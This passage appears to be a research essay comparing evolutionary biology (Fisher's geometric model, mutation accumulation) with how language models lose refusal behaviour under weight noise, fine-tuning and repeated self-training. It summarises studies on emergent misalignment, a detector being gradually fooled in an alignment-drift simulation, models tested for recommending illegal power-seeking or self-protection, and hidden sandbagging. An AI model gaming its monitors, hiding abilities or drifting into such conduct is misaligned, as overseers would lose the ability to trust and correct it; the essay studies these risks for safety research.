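With R = 1 and z = 0.6, this is 0.8. More precisely, the chance of failure is

Φ(√n (z² + r² − R²)/(2zr)),

where n is the number of traits. The formula holds for large n, and with three traits the chance follows from the area of a cap on a sphere, as in Fisher's own calculation.

| Step r | 3 traits | 100 traits | 10,000 traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 41% | 4% | 0% |
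| 0.75 | 46% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.85 | 54% | 79% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 58% | 94% | 100% |
| 1.20 | 78% | 100% | 100% |

With three traits, failure becomes gradually more common over a wide range of step sizes. With 10,000 traits, a step of 0.75 is almost certainly safe and a step of 0.85 is almost certainly fatal. The transition extends roughly z/√n on either side of the edge, which is 0.06 for 100 traits and 0.006 for 10,000.

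The edge moves closer as the system uses up its margin. At z = 0.9, the edge is at a step of 0.44 instead of 0.8, but a pass/fail test run before the step would give the same result in both cases.

The shape of the basin is weak evidence for Fisher's geometry, because many other models would also predict a sudden failure. It is more informative that Peng's and Chen's teams both found nearly the same curve in different random directions. If a model's safety had an effective dimension of only 4, the harm from random steps of equal length would typically vary by about 70%, because some steps would happen to lie closer to the sensitive directions. The similarity between the curves therefore suggests a higher effective dimension.

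This doesn't necessarily contradict the limit of about 4 implied by Guo and colleagues' measurements. Those measurements cover only the 64 most sensitive directions, but a random step also moves the model along billions of others, whose small effects may add up.

### Random changes that help

Fisher wanted to know how often a random change helps as well as how often it harms. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) measured this for language models. For each of several Qwen2.5 models, Gan and Isola made 500 copies, added random noise of size 0.001 to the weights, and tested the copies on school mathematics and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. In mathematics, 0% of the copies of the half-billion-parameter model did at least as well as the original, compared with 64% for the 32-billion-parameter model. In Countdown, the shares were 8% and 60%.

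In Fisher's model, at most half of random changes help. The shares above one half do not clearly break that rule, because they include ties and a copy whose changes made no real difference would equal or beat the original at least half the time by luck. Much of the trend may therefore occur because this amount of noise stops doing harm in larger models, as their wider basins would suggest. But Gan and Isola also found that larger models had more copies whose scores rose by a fixed margin, such as 5%, and this doesn't fully explain that result.

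The same random change affected different skills differently. Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies on seven tasks, including coding, chemistry and story writing, and found that the rankings agreed less as models got larger. The copies that improved most on one task often got worse at others. This is another example of pleiotropy, and it means that a copy a developer picks for its mathematics score may be no better than average at anything else.

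Random changes can also be used to improve a model. One method makes up to 5,000 randomly changed copies of a model, keeps the 50 that do best on 200 practice problems, and has those 50 vote on each answer. On several models, this did about as well as standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation. For a 3-billion-weight model, 12.3% of the answers on a mathematics test became correct because the vote fixed the answer itself, and another 19.0% because it fixed only the format.

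Gan and Isola found the same effect in a toy network that learned to continue curves. After training on many kinds of curve, random changes to the network's weights produced copies that continued a straight line better than the original. When the network was trained only on straight lines, it already continued them almost perfectly, and random changes could not improve it, as Fisher's model predicts for a system at its optimum.

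### Two other explanations

Gan and Isola concluded that a large model's weights lie in a "thicket" of specialists, each better than the original at some task. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains without changing the weights. They added a fixed random bonus or penalty to the model's score for each possible next fragment of text. They then selected the best sets of bonuses and penalties and took a vote among the answers those sets produced.

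This method raised one 7-billion-weight model's score on a test of competition mathematics from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for random changes to the weights. In a repeat of the comparison under Gan and Isola's original conditions, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Most of the gain seems to come from having varied answers, discarding the worst sources and voting.

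Single copies were much less impressive. The best one beat the original by 11 percentage points on the Countdown problems used to select it, but by only 2.4 points on a new set. On 200 new problems, top-ranked copies averaged 69.7%, copies chosen at random 69.4% and the original 67.7%. This suggests that a copy's rank on a 200-problem selection test depends mostly on luck. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that useful specialists may still exist near the original weights, and they tested no model above 7 billion weights.

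They also measured how large a random step can be before its effect stops being linear. While the effect is linear, reversing the step reverses the effect, so help and harm are equally likely, as they are for the tiniest turns of Fisher's knobs. In their 7-billion-weight model, a linear approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes in the model's preferred next fragment at noise of 0.001, but only 25.3% at 0.006. Qwen2.5-7B lost its ability to write code at that same noise level. The two models are different, so the match may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that as steps grow, curvature outweighs the linear effect and causes most of the damage.

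Gröger, Wen and Brbić offer another explanation of the thicket in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (2026). They found that fine-tuning mostly shifts a model in the same direction whatever the input, and that this shift brings out an ability the model already has. Adding a fixed list of numbers to each layer's output raised average accuracy on 17 tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%, which matched LoRA fine-tuning. On this account, a random change produces a specialist when it happens to shift the model in roughly the right direction.

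If so, random search should succeed more often when many different weight changes produce the behaviour. Gröger and colleagues tested this with nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or copying the input. They trained a weight change for each behaviour in 18 models, then varied its size and direction to see how far it could be off and still work. Typically, half the gain remained between 0.61 and 1.86 times the trained size and up to 50 degrees from the trained direction. A random search found specialists in none of the quarter of cases with the narrowest range of working changes, and in 17% of the quarter with the widest.

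None of these nine behaviours was harmful. But if the explanation is right, a random change could equally bring out an unwanted behaviour that the model had learned but did not normally show. The risk would depend on how wide that behaviour's region of weights is, which testing refusals near the original weights wouldn't reveal.

### Honesty and goals

The safety results of Peng and Chen and their colleagues all concern refusals, mostly of blunt requests from a single collection. None of these five studies tests how random changes affect a model's honesty or the goals it pursues as an agent.

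A wide basin for refusals is weak evidence of a wide basin for honesty. Chen and colleagues found that easy tasks tend to have wider basins than hard ones, and refusing an openly harmful request is easy. Telling the truth when a lie would please the user, or reporting one's own mistake in the middle of a long task, may depend on finer distinctions. Peng and colleagues' test also used only 80 requests, so it would have about a 45% chance of missing a failure that occurs in one of every hundred requests on average.

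Random changes could also make a dishonest model more honest. Gan and Isola discuss a suggestion by Tice and colleagues (2025) that such changes can restore abilities a model has learned to hide by deliberately doing badly on tests. They doubt that this explains the gains from their own method, because it also improved OLMo 3, whose training data and methods are public and include nothing meant to make it hide its abilities. If random changes can disrupt a habit of hiding abilities, they can presumably disrupt a habit of honest reporting too.

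Researchers could measure honesty with the same altered copies. They would ask each copy questions that the original model answers correctly, in situations that reward a false answer, and plot the rate of false answers against the noise level. But noise also erases facts from a model, and a false answer caused by a lost fact isn't a lie. The researchers would therefore also need to ask each copy the same questions without the reward, and count only false answers to questions that the copy answers correctly in that case.

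## Whether the size of a training update predicts lost safety behaviour

When developers train a model, their choice of data influences the direction of the change in its weights, and their training settings influence its size. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions could weaken a chatbot's refusals, and that as few as ten examples written to break those refusals could do so. Many later papers treated the damage from harmless data as an unavoidable result of fine-tuning, but some of it may come from training steps that are too large.

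### Turning down the learning rate

Most developers train language models with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. One step therefore moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most, whether the gradient is large or small. The learning rate thus controls step size fairly directly.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chatbot on Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 harmless instructions with answers. With ordinary settings, the fine-tuned model complied with 16.0% of harmful requests. They then tried lower learning rates and larger batches (more examples averaged per step), and made more passes through the data to compensate for slower learning. The best combination reduced compliance to 4.6% and raised a general helpfulness score from 4.46 to 4.89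 out of 10.

The table shows how the ordinary and the best settings compared on three kinds of request, for three models trained on Dolly.

| Test | Llama 2, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Phi-3, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with blunt harmful requests | 16.0% → 4.6% | 63.5% → 13.3% | 49.0% → 18.3% |
| Compliance with jailbreak prompts | 57.5% → 48.9% | 83.1% → 66.7% | 80.0% → 65.7% |
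| Score on complex harmless requests | 80.5 → 74.8 | 88.6 → 80.0 | 82.9 → 77.6 |

The relative improvement was much smaller for jailbreaks than for blunt requests. All three models also did worse on harmless requests, so part of the gain may come from refusing more requests of every kind.

*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) also reports that harm depends on the learning rate. After fine-tuning on harmless examples selected because they damage safety, harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵.

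A low learning rate can also preserve old behaviour simply because the model learns less. In *Retaining by Doing*, cutting the rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ reduced the damage to other tasks, but the model didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task even with ten passes through the data instead of two. Kim and colleagues could have missed a cost like this, because they scored general helpfulness and not a specific new skill. (*Retaining by Doing* does include two safety tests, but it averages them with the other tasks.)

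### Longer training

More training steps usually move the weights further from their starting values. Guo and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights on either 100 or 5,000 harmless examples. The table also lists the number of steps, calculated from their batch sizes, and the model's score on a knowledge test where guessing would get 25%.

| Training | Steps | Harmful requests answered | Knowledge score |
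|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 25 | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 1,250 | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | about 20 | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | about 785 | 44.8% | 65.3% |

When training could change all the weights, refusals collapsed within 25 steps. Fifty times as many steps made them no worse, but knowledge kept falling, almost to the level of guessing. A model this damaged may write nonsense, which a judge wouldn't count as harmful, so the 71.2% could be an underestimate. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, refusals declined as training went on. Guo and colleagues don't report how far the weights moved in either case.

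Guo and colleagues trained all the weights at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which Kim and colleagues give as an example of a high rate, and did not try a lower one. Training on just 100 Dolly examples raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded to 66.9%. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model on 3,000 random Dolly examples at 2 × 10⁻⁵, after which 9.8% of harmful requests succeeded. This is only a hint that the learning rate matters, because the two teams used different harmful requests and different judges, but the gap is large.

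Adding data can reduce the harm. *Benign Samples Matter!* reports that harmfulness peaked at 50 to 100 of the selected examples and then fell as more were added, probably because the extra examples were less damaging.

Guo and colleagues also repaired the models with only a few safety examples. Ten brought compliance back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Training on so few examples is very unlikely to have returned the weights to their original values. If it didn't, a model can be far from its original weights and still refuse, so distance alone can't determine whether safety survives.

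### Whether one large step is the danger

Bach and colleagues argue that a single large step can push a model from safe to unsafe, while many small ones might keep it safe. They don't test this in their own experiments but infer it from the sharp edge of the safety basin, which Peng and colleagues found using random noise.

The researchers computed the gradient of each Dolly example in the original model. In separate runs, they then trained on the 20% of examples with the largest gradients, the 20% nearest the median, or a random 20%, using the same learning rate each time. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded and the KL divergence from the original model.

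| Examples used | Qwen2.5, 7 billion: success | KL | Llama 3.1, 8 billion: success | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0 | 3.2% | 0 |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 0.17 | 4.9% | 0.06 |
| Random | 12.7% | 0.23 | 9.8% | 0.11 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.25 | 15.1% | 0.14 |

Bach and colleagues used a version of Adam, which cancels out most of the difference in gradient size, so the steps were probably of similar length in all three cases. Their result is therefore probably not evidence that large steps do more harm. The examples did differ in what they taught. Those with the largest gradients had answers of about 12 tokens (fragments of text) on average, compared with 55 for those near the median, and many asked the model to classify something. A chatbot that usually gives long answers has to change the way it answers to match them.

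Another experiment capped the size of the gradient directly. After the model was trained on four subjects in turn, harmful requests succeeded 36.7% of the time on average with a cap of 1.0, 31.2% with a cap of 0.5 and 32.4% with a cap of 0.1. Selecting examples near the median lowered the rate to 10.2%. Bach and colleagues reasonably conclude that the choice of examples matters more than the size of the gradient, but a cap is a poor test of step size under Adam. If most gradients exceed the cap, lowering it shrinks them all by the same factor, and Adam then undoes the shrinking. The differences between the caps are also well within the spread of the results, about 14 points.

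Bach and colleagues also describe a drop of 32.5 percentage points in mathematics as "single-step forgetting", but the step was a whole course of training on medical questions, not one update of the weights.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes a training method that constrains how far a model can drift from its aligned version. The constraint has no effect until the model has begun to change, so the first few steps could break the alignment. To prevent this, the method raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps.

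### Smooth decline in image generators

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, report that safety declined smoothly as they raised the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. (They call this range one order of magnitude, but it is two.) They saw no sudden collapse, which a sharp threshold for safety should produce at some learning rate. They studied image generators, not language models. Earlier researchers had altered these generators to stop them producing violent or sexual pictures, and Alam and colleagues fine-tuned them on harmless ones.

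They define their robustness score as

R = 1/(1 + e^Δ),

where Δ is the rise in the percentage of harmful images. A score of 0.5 therefore means no change. A rise of 5 percentage points gives a score of 0.007 and a rise of 50 gives practically zero, so a sudden jump from 5 to 50 would be invisible on a graph of R. The published scores don't quite fit the formula either. One method starts with 0.2% harmful images, and its score of 0.726 would require a fall of about 1 percentage point, to below zero. Whatever formula produced the scores, they are a poor guide to how abruptly safety fails.

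The average across harmful prompts can also change smoothly even if each prompt has its own sharp threshold, as each copy of the enzyme that Bloom and colleagues mutated did.

*SPQR* better supports a different conclusion, that the effect of fine-tuning depends heavily on the pictures and captions used. With the learning rate held fixed, one generator scored 0.275 after training on pictures with Arabic captions and 0.960 after training on medical images. Smaller updates also did not always do less damage. Alam and colleagues compared LoRA with training all the weights for several times as many passes. LoRA preserved safety better for six of the 11 safety methods they tested, worse for four, and equally well for one.

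### Which measure of size works best

Shenfeld and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of measures of change. They trained a small network to recognise clothes and to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure accounted for.

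| Measure of change | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the old model to the new, on the digits | 96% |
| KL divergence the other way round | 93% |
| Total variation (another comparison of output probabilities) | 80% |
| Weight change, scaled by how sensitive the old task is to each weight | 58% |
| Weight change, largest stretch in any direction (spectral norm) | 58% |
| Change in the network's internal signals | 52–55% |
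| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 34% |

Reinforcement learning seemed to change only a few weights, but this was an effect of rounding. The format that stored the weights had too few digits to record very small changes. Repeating the training in a more precise format made the pattern disappear and left performance the same.

One experiment came close to showing that KL divergence causes the forgetting. The network could label an even digit with any even number and still be right, which left many equally correct sets of labels. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which labels would change the network's outputs least. Training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

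This evidence concerns lost abilities. The same paper's language model tests include one of truthfulness, on questions that people often get wrong, but none of refusals. The best available comparison for refusals is in Bach and colleagues' experiment, where a higher KL divergence went with more harm in both models. However, the experiment included only three fine-tuned versions of each model. Llama was also less safe at a divergence of 0.14 than Qwen was at 0.17, so a limit chosen for one model might not suit another.

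Predicting damage is also easier than preventing it. When Bach and colleagues penalised KL divergence during training, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 36.7% to 33.5% in one model, barely changed in a second (44.2% to 43.6%) and rose slightly in a third. *Retaining by Doing* found that reinforcement learning usually preserved other abilities just as well without a KL penalty. It attributes reinforcement learning's advantage in preserving these abilities to training on the model's own current answers. Training on answers the model generated at the start of each pass through the data gave much of the same protection.

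The length of an update in weight space is a worse predictor. Kim and colleagues found that models whose weights had moved further tended to comply with more harmful requests, but they give no figure for the strength of the relationship. When they penalised the squared distance from the original weights, compliance fell only from 16.0% to 14.4% after training on Dolly, and it stayed at 18.5% after training on Alpaca, another set of harmless instructions. They also tried a method that uses safety examples to correct any step that would make the model less safe. On Dolly, this brought compliance down to 0.6%, with the same helpfulness score (3.81) as the distance penalty. Correcting the direction therefore worked far better than limiting the distance, although a stronger distance penalty might have lowered compliance further.

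Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* that if an update moves the weights a distance of at most ε from the aligned model, the safety loss rises by at most Lε, where L is the loss's greatest sensitivity to the weights within that distance. This bound holds even for the worst direction of update, so it is little help in predicting what a typical update will do.

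Their experiments with Llama 2 confirmed that a smaller ε preserves more of the aligned behaviour, but the model also learned less than when they mixed alignment data into the training. What they measured as safety was the model's loss on Orca, a general collection of instructions, and not whether it refused anything. (Their bound on how much the model can still learn also fails when ε is very small, because it implies a fixed improvement even if the weights hardly move.)

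On present evidence, KL divergence on the new task is the best predictor of lost abilities, and the length of the weight change is a poor one. No measure has a comparable record of predicting lost refusals. For a given model and data set, a lower learning rate usually does less damage, but which rates are safe may depend on the data set.

### When the data matter more than the size

Kim and colleagues trained the same Llama 2 model on 15,000 examples from Orca, about as many as there are in Dolly. The model then complied with none of the harmful requests, and with 0.19% after 50,000 examples, while scoring higher for helpfulness than after Dolly. Orca's similarity to a set of safety examples was too low to explain much. Bach and colleagues' results suggest that Orca's detailed explanations, written by GPT-4, probably require less change from a chatbot's usual style than Dolly's short answers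 do, which could be another explanation.

At the other extreme, one set of ten examples teaches a model to be an "absolutely obedient agent". None of the examples is openly harmful, but after training on them the model complied with 45.8% of harmful requests. With the best settings, it complied with none. This gentler training did not lower the helpfulness score, which was 3.03 in both cases. It may have worked because the model never learned to be obedient. When the behaviour being taught is itself the problem, a smaller step protects the model only by teaching it less of that behaviour.

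The hardest case for any limit on update size is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. For example, models that Springer and colleagues trained on bad medical advice became much more willing to answer openly harmful requests. Very small updates may be enough to cause this damage. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that a short training run on harmful answers moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights less than a thousandth as far as random steps that did no visible harm. A size limit strict enough to stop the harmful update would probably also stop most useful training.

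### An experiment to separate size from content

In nearly all of these studies, the size and content of the update changed together, or the researchers varied one without measuring the other. An experiment needing fairly little compute could separate their effects. Researchers would train three copies of one model on each of six data sets, such as Dolly, Orca, maths problems and bad medical advice, using a different random seed for each copy. Subtracting the original model's weights from those of each trained copy would give 18 updates. They would then scale every update to the same five lengths, add each scaled update to the original model and test the resulting 90 models on several hundred harmful requests.

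If the size of an update determines how much safety a model loses, updates of the same length should cause about the same loss whatever the training data. If Orca's update is still harmless at a length where Dolly's breaks refusals, length is the wrong measure, and the researchers could match the updates by KL divergence instead. In a similar test on a small network, Shenfeld and colleagues found that different sets of labels led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but the network forgot the same amount at a given KL divergence.

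The researchers would also need to record how much each model had learned, since a model that has learned nothing will keep its refusals. Shrinking a finished update isn't the same as stopping training early, because the weights can follow a curved path during training, so the researchers should also test versions saved along the way.

Researchers could test whether large individual steps are especially dangerous by training a model on the same data at learning rates a hundredfold apart and stopping each run when the weights had moved the same distance. If the damage to safety behaviour was the same in each run, large steps would not be especially dangerous.

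Comparing the five lengths would also show how the safety loss grows with the length of the update, provided the researchers measured the probability of refusal and not just whether the model refused. If the loss doubles when the length doubles, most of it comes from overlap with a harmful direction. If it quadruples, most of it comes from curvature, as Fisher's model would predict for a system at its optimum.

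## Whether many small changes add up to the same harm

A developer worried about one large update can make a hundred small ones instead. Whether that is safer depends on how the effects of the small updates add up.

### How far small steps go

Suppose that each update has length 1 and that a model stays safe within a distance of 100 from where it started. If every update points the same way, the model leaves the safe region after 100 updates. If each points in an independent random direction, the updates partly cancel, and k of them typically move the model only √k. It then takes about 10,000 updates to leave. (For steps of length s, the distances are sk and s√k.)

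Even a slight bias in the updates can make the model leave the safe region much sooner. Suppose the updates are random except that each one also moves the model by 0.05 in the same direction. For the first 400 updates, the random part moves the model further than the bias does, but after that the bias moves it further. The model then leaves the safe region after about 1,800 updates instead of 10,000.

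Small random steps are safer mainly because they don't go very far. In Fisher's model, several small random steps do as much harm on average as one large one if they move the system equally far, and the same is true of several mutations at once.

Splitting a change into smaller updates helps if its benefits add up and its side effects don't. If the side effects are random, ten updates of a tenth the size make the same progress with a tenth of the expected harm. If the side effects always point the same way, the ten small updates do as much harm as one large update.

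Training at a lower learning rate often has the same side effects, because it follows nearly the same path in smaller steps. In the earlier one-weight model with loss 5w², one step at a learning rate of 0.02 takes w from 1 to 0.8, and ten steps at 0.002 take it to 0.82. If moving along that path damages the model's honesty, smaller steps will damage it too. They help only if someone tests the model between steps, notices the damage and can stop or go back to an earlier version.

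### Evolution with almost no selection

In evolution, natural selection tests each mutation. Biologists can nearly remove this selection in a *mutation accumulation* experiment by repeatedly picking one individual at random to found the next population, so that chance determines which mutations survive. *Evolution of a Higher Intracellular Oxidizing Environment in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that in worms bred this way, any mutation that lowers fitness by less than 25% accumulates as if it were harmless.

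The damaged *E. coli* strains that Perfeito and colleagues allowed to recover came from an experiment of this kind. Researchers had taken 50 lines of bacteria with faulty DNA repair and restarted each line from a single cell every day. After 10 days, half the lines still had more than 97% of their ancestor's fitness. After 50 days, only one did, and average fitness had fallen by about 10%. The logarithm of average fitness fell in almost a straight line, with no sudden collapse.

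Some organisms declined much faster. *Rapid Increase in frequency of gene copy-number variants during experimental evolution* describes five lines of worms whose DNA repair the researchers had suppressed. Their average number of offspring fell from 464 to 31 in 50 generations, then rose after the researchers restored DNA repair and let the populations grow. *Mutation accumulation in Tetrahymena* reports that all 20 lines of one single-celled species died out within 16 transfers, while a related species lost only two lines.

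Even a little selection can change the result. *Frequent Beneficial Mutations during Single-Colony Serial Transfer of Streptococcus pneumoniae* reports that average fitness rose even though the researchers transferred a single colony each day. In *Selection in a growing colony biases results of mutation accumulation experiments*, 10 of 22 *E. coli* lines grew faster by the fortieth transfer, although the average fell. Each colony grows large between transfers, which gives fitter cells time to outnumber the rest.

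### Harms that slip past selection

In 1973 the Japanese geneticist Tomoko Ohta proposed that most mutations in DNA are slightly harmful, and that selection reliably removes them only if the harm is larger than about 1/N, where N is the effective population size. Biologists call this the *nearly neutral theory*. A formula of Kimura's gives the chance that a mutation with fitness effect s spreads through the whole population:

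(1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−2Ns)).

A harmless mutation spreads with probability 1/N. The table applies the formula to a population of 23, the effective size in the experiment with 50 *E. coli* lines. The last column multiplies the harm from each kind of mutation by its relative chance of spreading. If all kinds are equally common, this gives each kind's share of the total damage.

| Harm from one mutation | Chance of spreading, relative to a harmless mutation | Contribution to total damage |
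|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 80% | 0.8 |
| 3.5% | 42% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5 |

Mutations that do about 3.5% harm hurt the population most, because they are bad enough to matter but mild enough to get past selection fairly often. Selection is more sensitive in a larger population, so the most damaging mutations there are milder, with a harm of about 0.8/N, where N is the population size.

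Severe damage can be easier to remove than moderate damage. In *Purging Deleterious Mutations under Self Fertilization*, researchers exposed worms to a mutation-causing chemical for five generations. Fertility fell as the dose rose to 80 millimolar but was surprisingly high at higher doses, possibly because selection removed the badly damaged worms more efficiently.

In *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects*, Plavskin, de Biase and colleagues (2024) measured how much harm a typical mutation does. They filmed tiny colonies of 70 yeast strains descended from lines that had accumulated mutations for 2,000 generations. Each strain had about four known substitutions. Compared with their original ancestor, 56% of the strains grew significantly more slowly and 4% grew faster. The average substitution changed growth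 by only about 0.4%, nearly always for the worse, and most changed it by far less.

Common laboratory tests would miss most of these mutations individually. Plavskin and colleagues cite a study in which repeated measurements of yeast growth varied by about 3%, and *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations* counts any effect within 2.5% as neutral because of measurement error. But a hundred successive losses of 0.4% would reduce growth by a third.

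### More changes than selection can sort

Raising the mutation rate produces more mutations, both beneficial and harmful, for selection to act on in each generation. In *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) engineered four strains whose mutation rates differed more than a hundredfold and let eight populations of each evolve for 3,000 generations. The table gives the average gain in fitness, based on growth rate, and the number of mutations that more than half of a population carried by the end.

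| Mutation rate | Gain in fitness | Common mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Second lowest | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Second highest | 1.1 | 12 |
| Highest | 0.6 | 68 |

At the highest mutation rate, most of the populations that ended with low fitness had first gained fitness and then lost it. The gains have standard errors of about 0.2, and the strain with the largest gain also started with the lowest fitness, so it had more to gain. But *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation* found much the same pattern in 12 strains exposed to antibiotics. Resistance evolved faster as the mutation rate rose, except in the strain with the highest rate, where it slowed sharply.

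Damage can also build up while fitness is still rising. In the long *E. coli* experiment, six of the 12 populations evolved very high mutation rates and kept adapting. In *Mutator genomes decay, despite sustained fitness gains, in a long-term experiment* (2017), Couce, Caudwell and colleagues looked for signs that selection was removing harmful mutations from these six. The signs were clear in bacteria that had diverged in nature, where a DNA change that left the protein unaltered was about 17 times as likely to survive as one that altered it. The six populations showed almost no such difference, and their genomes looked much like those from mutation accumulation experiments.

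Couce and colleagues attribute this to how beneficial mutations spread. These bacteria don't exchange DNA, so when a strongly beneficial mutation spreads, the rest of the genome it arose in spreads too, including any slightly harmful mutations. Similarly, a developer who accepts an AI update for its higher test score also accepts its side effects.

Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, showed what such damage can do to abilities that selection no longer tests. The bacteria had lived on glucose throughout, so Leiby and Marx grew them on other foods and compared them with their ancestors. At generation 20,000, the populations with high mutation rates did better than their ancestors in 47 cases and worse in 41, so a check at that point would have given little cause for concern. By generation 50,000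 they did better in 39 cases and worse in 115, although they were well adapted to glucose. Populations with normal mutation rates still did better in 80 cases and worse in 52.

### The argument over gradual change in AI

Some people find gradual progress in AI reassuring because methods that kept one model safe will probably work on a slightly more capable one, and developers can correct new faults while they are still minor. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes a training method along these lines. In each round, the method searches for the current model's safety failures, has the same model suggest repairs, and scores them for security, usefulness and needless refusals, among other things. The model then trains on the best repairs, and the next round starts from the new version's failures.

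The objection is that correcting the faults a test finds leaves in place the faults it misses. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, calls one version of this objection the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an initially aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment at every stage, as long as their measures of alignment are fixed and unreliable.

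For example, suppose that 1% of a company's AI agents go wrong in each round, and that a test catches 99% of those, which the company replaces with sound ones. Only one agent in 10,000 goes wrong unnoticed per round, but the company never removes these agents, so they accumulate. About 10% of the agents are bad after 1,000 rounds, and 63% after 10,000.

Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents and found that the share of aligned agents fell more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, because the agents differed in how quickly they became misaligned. The test kept catching the unstable agents, and the simulation replaced them with agents that inherited traits from the remaining population. The decline was faster when very stable agents were rare at the start. This protection also depends on having many competing agents, and a developer who updates a single model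 has no more stable model to copy.

Their second simulation used gradient descent on a model with four parameters. Training rewarded the model when a detector rated it as aligned, which could happen because the model became more aligned or because the detector became less accurate. Each correction did some of both, so the detector gradually came to give a rating of full alignment regardless of the model's actual alignment. When the researchers penalized fooling the detector, alignment no longer fell to zero.

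Clymer and colleagues also point out that hidden misalignment, like alignment, is a special state, so a model might drift out of it as easily as into it. The hypothesis therefore holds only if hidden misalignment occupies a much larger region of weights than alignment does, a path connects the two without hurting performance, and long training favours larger regions. Fisher's model has this kind of asymmetry. With 100 traits, the region within distance 2 of the optimum is about 10³⁰ times as large as the region within distance 1. But that doesn't show that real models have the same asymmetry, or that misalignment in the larger region would stay hidden.

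They also ran a small experiment. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights on ordinary instructions and tested whether it would recommend illegal actions to gain power or protect itself. Its behaviour changed little. In GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, misbehaviour rose and then fell again. They guess that the hypothesis is either false or describes an effect too slow to be a problem, though they think stronger models could behave differently.

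### Safety from one round to the next

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks the safety of a Mistral and a Llama 3 chatbot trained on a series of tasks in six different orders. Before training, 52.1% of harmful requests succeeded against Mistral and 5.8% against Llama. Both models ended up less safe in every order. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that the damage from one round of fine-tuning compounds over several, and these results support that for the sequence as a whole. But a later round can undo some of the harm. In one order, Mistral's rate reached 72.9% at the second checkpoint after training began and fell to 57.9% at the third.

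Models that improve themselves show a similar loss. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed three model families through 500 steps of two self-training methods. Refusal rates fell by about 25 percentage points and settled at 70–75%. The paper predicts that longer runs will do more damage, but the settled rate is weak evidence for that, because steady drift in one direction would have kept lowering it. Perhaps the updates got smaller as the models ran out of things to improve.

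*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that rounds of training that look harmless can add up to harm. In recursive self-distillation, a model learns from a teacher's answers, and the teacher is an updated version of the model. The first teacher's 20 answers were all safe, yet over repeated rounds the models complied with more and more harmful requests. Training directly on those 20 answers slightly reduced compliance, and keeping the original teacher throughout did not increase it. The increase therefore came from updating the teacher, and checking the first round's data would have revealed no problem.

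The training method matters too. *Your Agent May Misevolve* compared two ways of training a model on problems it had generated itself. The model behaved safely in 63.5% of tests after reinforcement learning and in 52.25% after imitating the solutions.

Comparing overall failure rates can also understate how much has changed. In *SEABench* (2026), agents that had modified themselves failed 1,105 of 3,435 safety tests, and unmodified agents failed 833 of them. The modified agents failed 514 tests that the unmodified agents passed, but passed 242 that the unmodified agents failed. Some of these differences are probably due to chance.

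None of these experiments compared one large change with the same change made in small pieces, so they can't show whether splitting it helps. Researchers could find out how the steps add up by saving a model after each update and measuring how far it has moved from the start. If four times as many updates move it four times as far, the updates all point in the same direction, but if they move it only twice as far, their directions are closer to random.

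### Harm too small for the test

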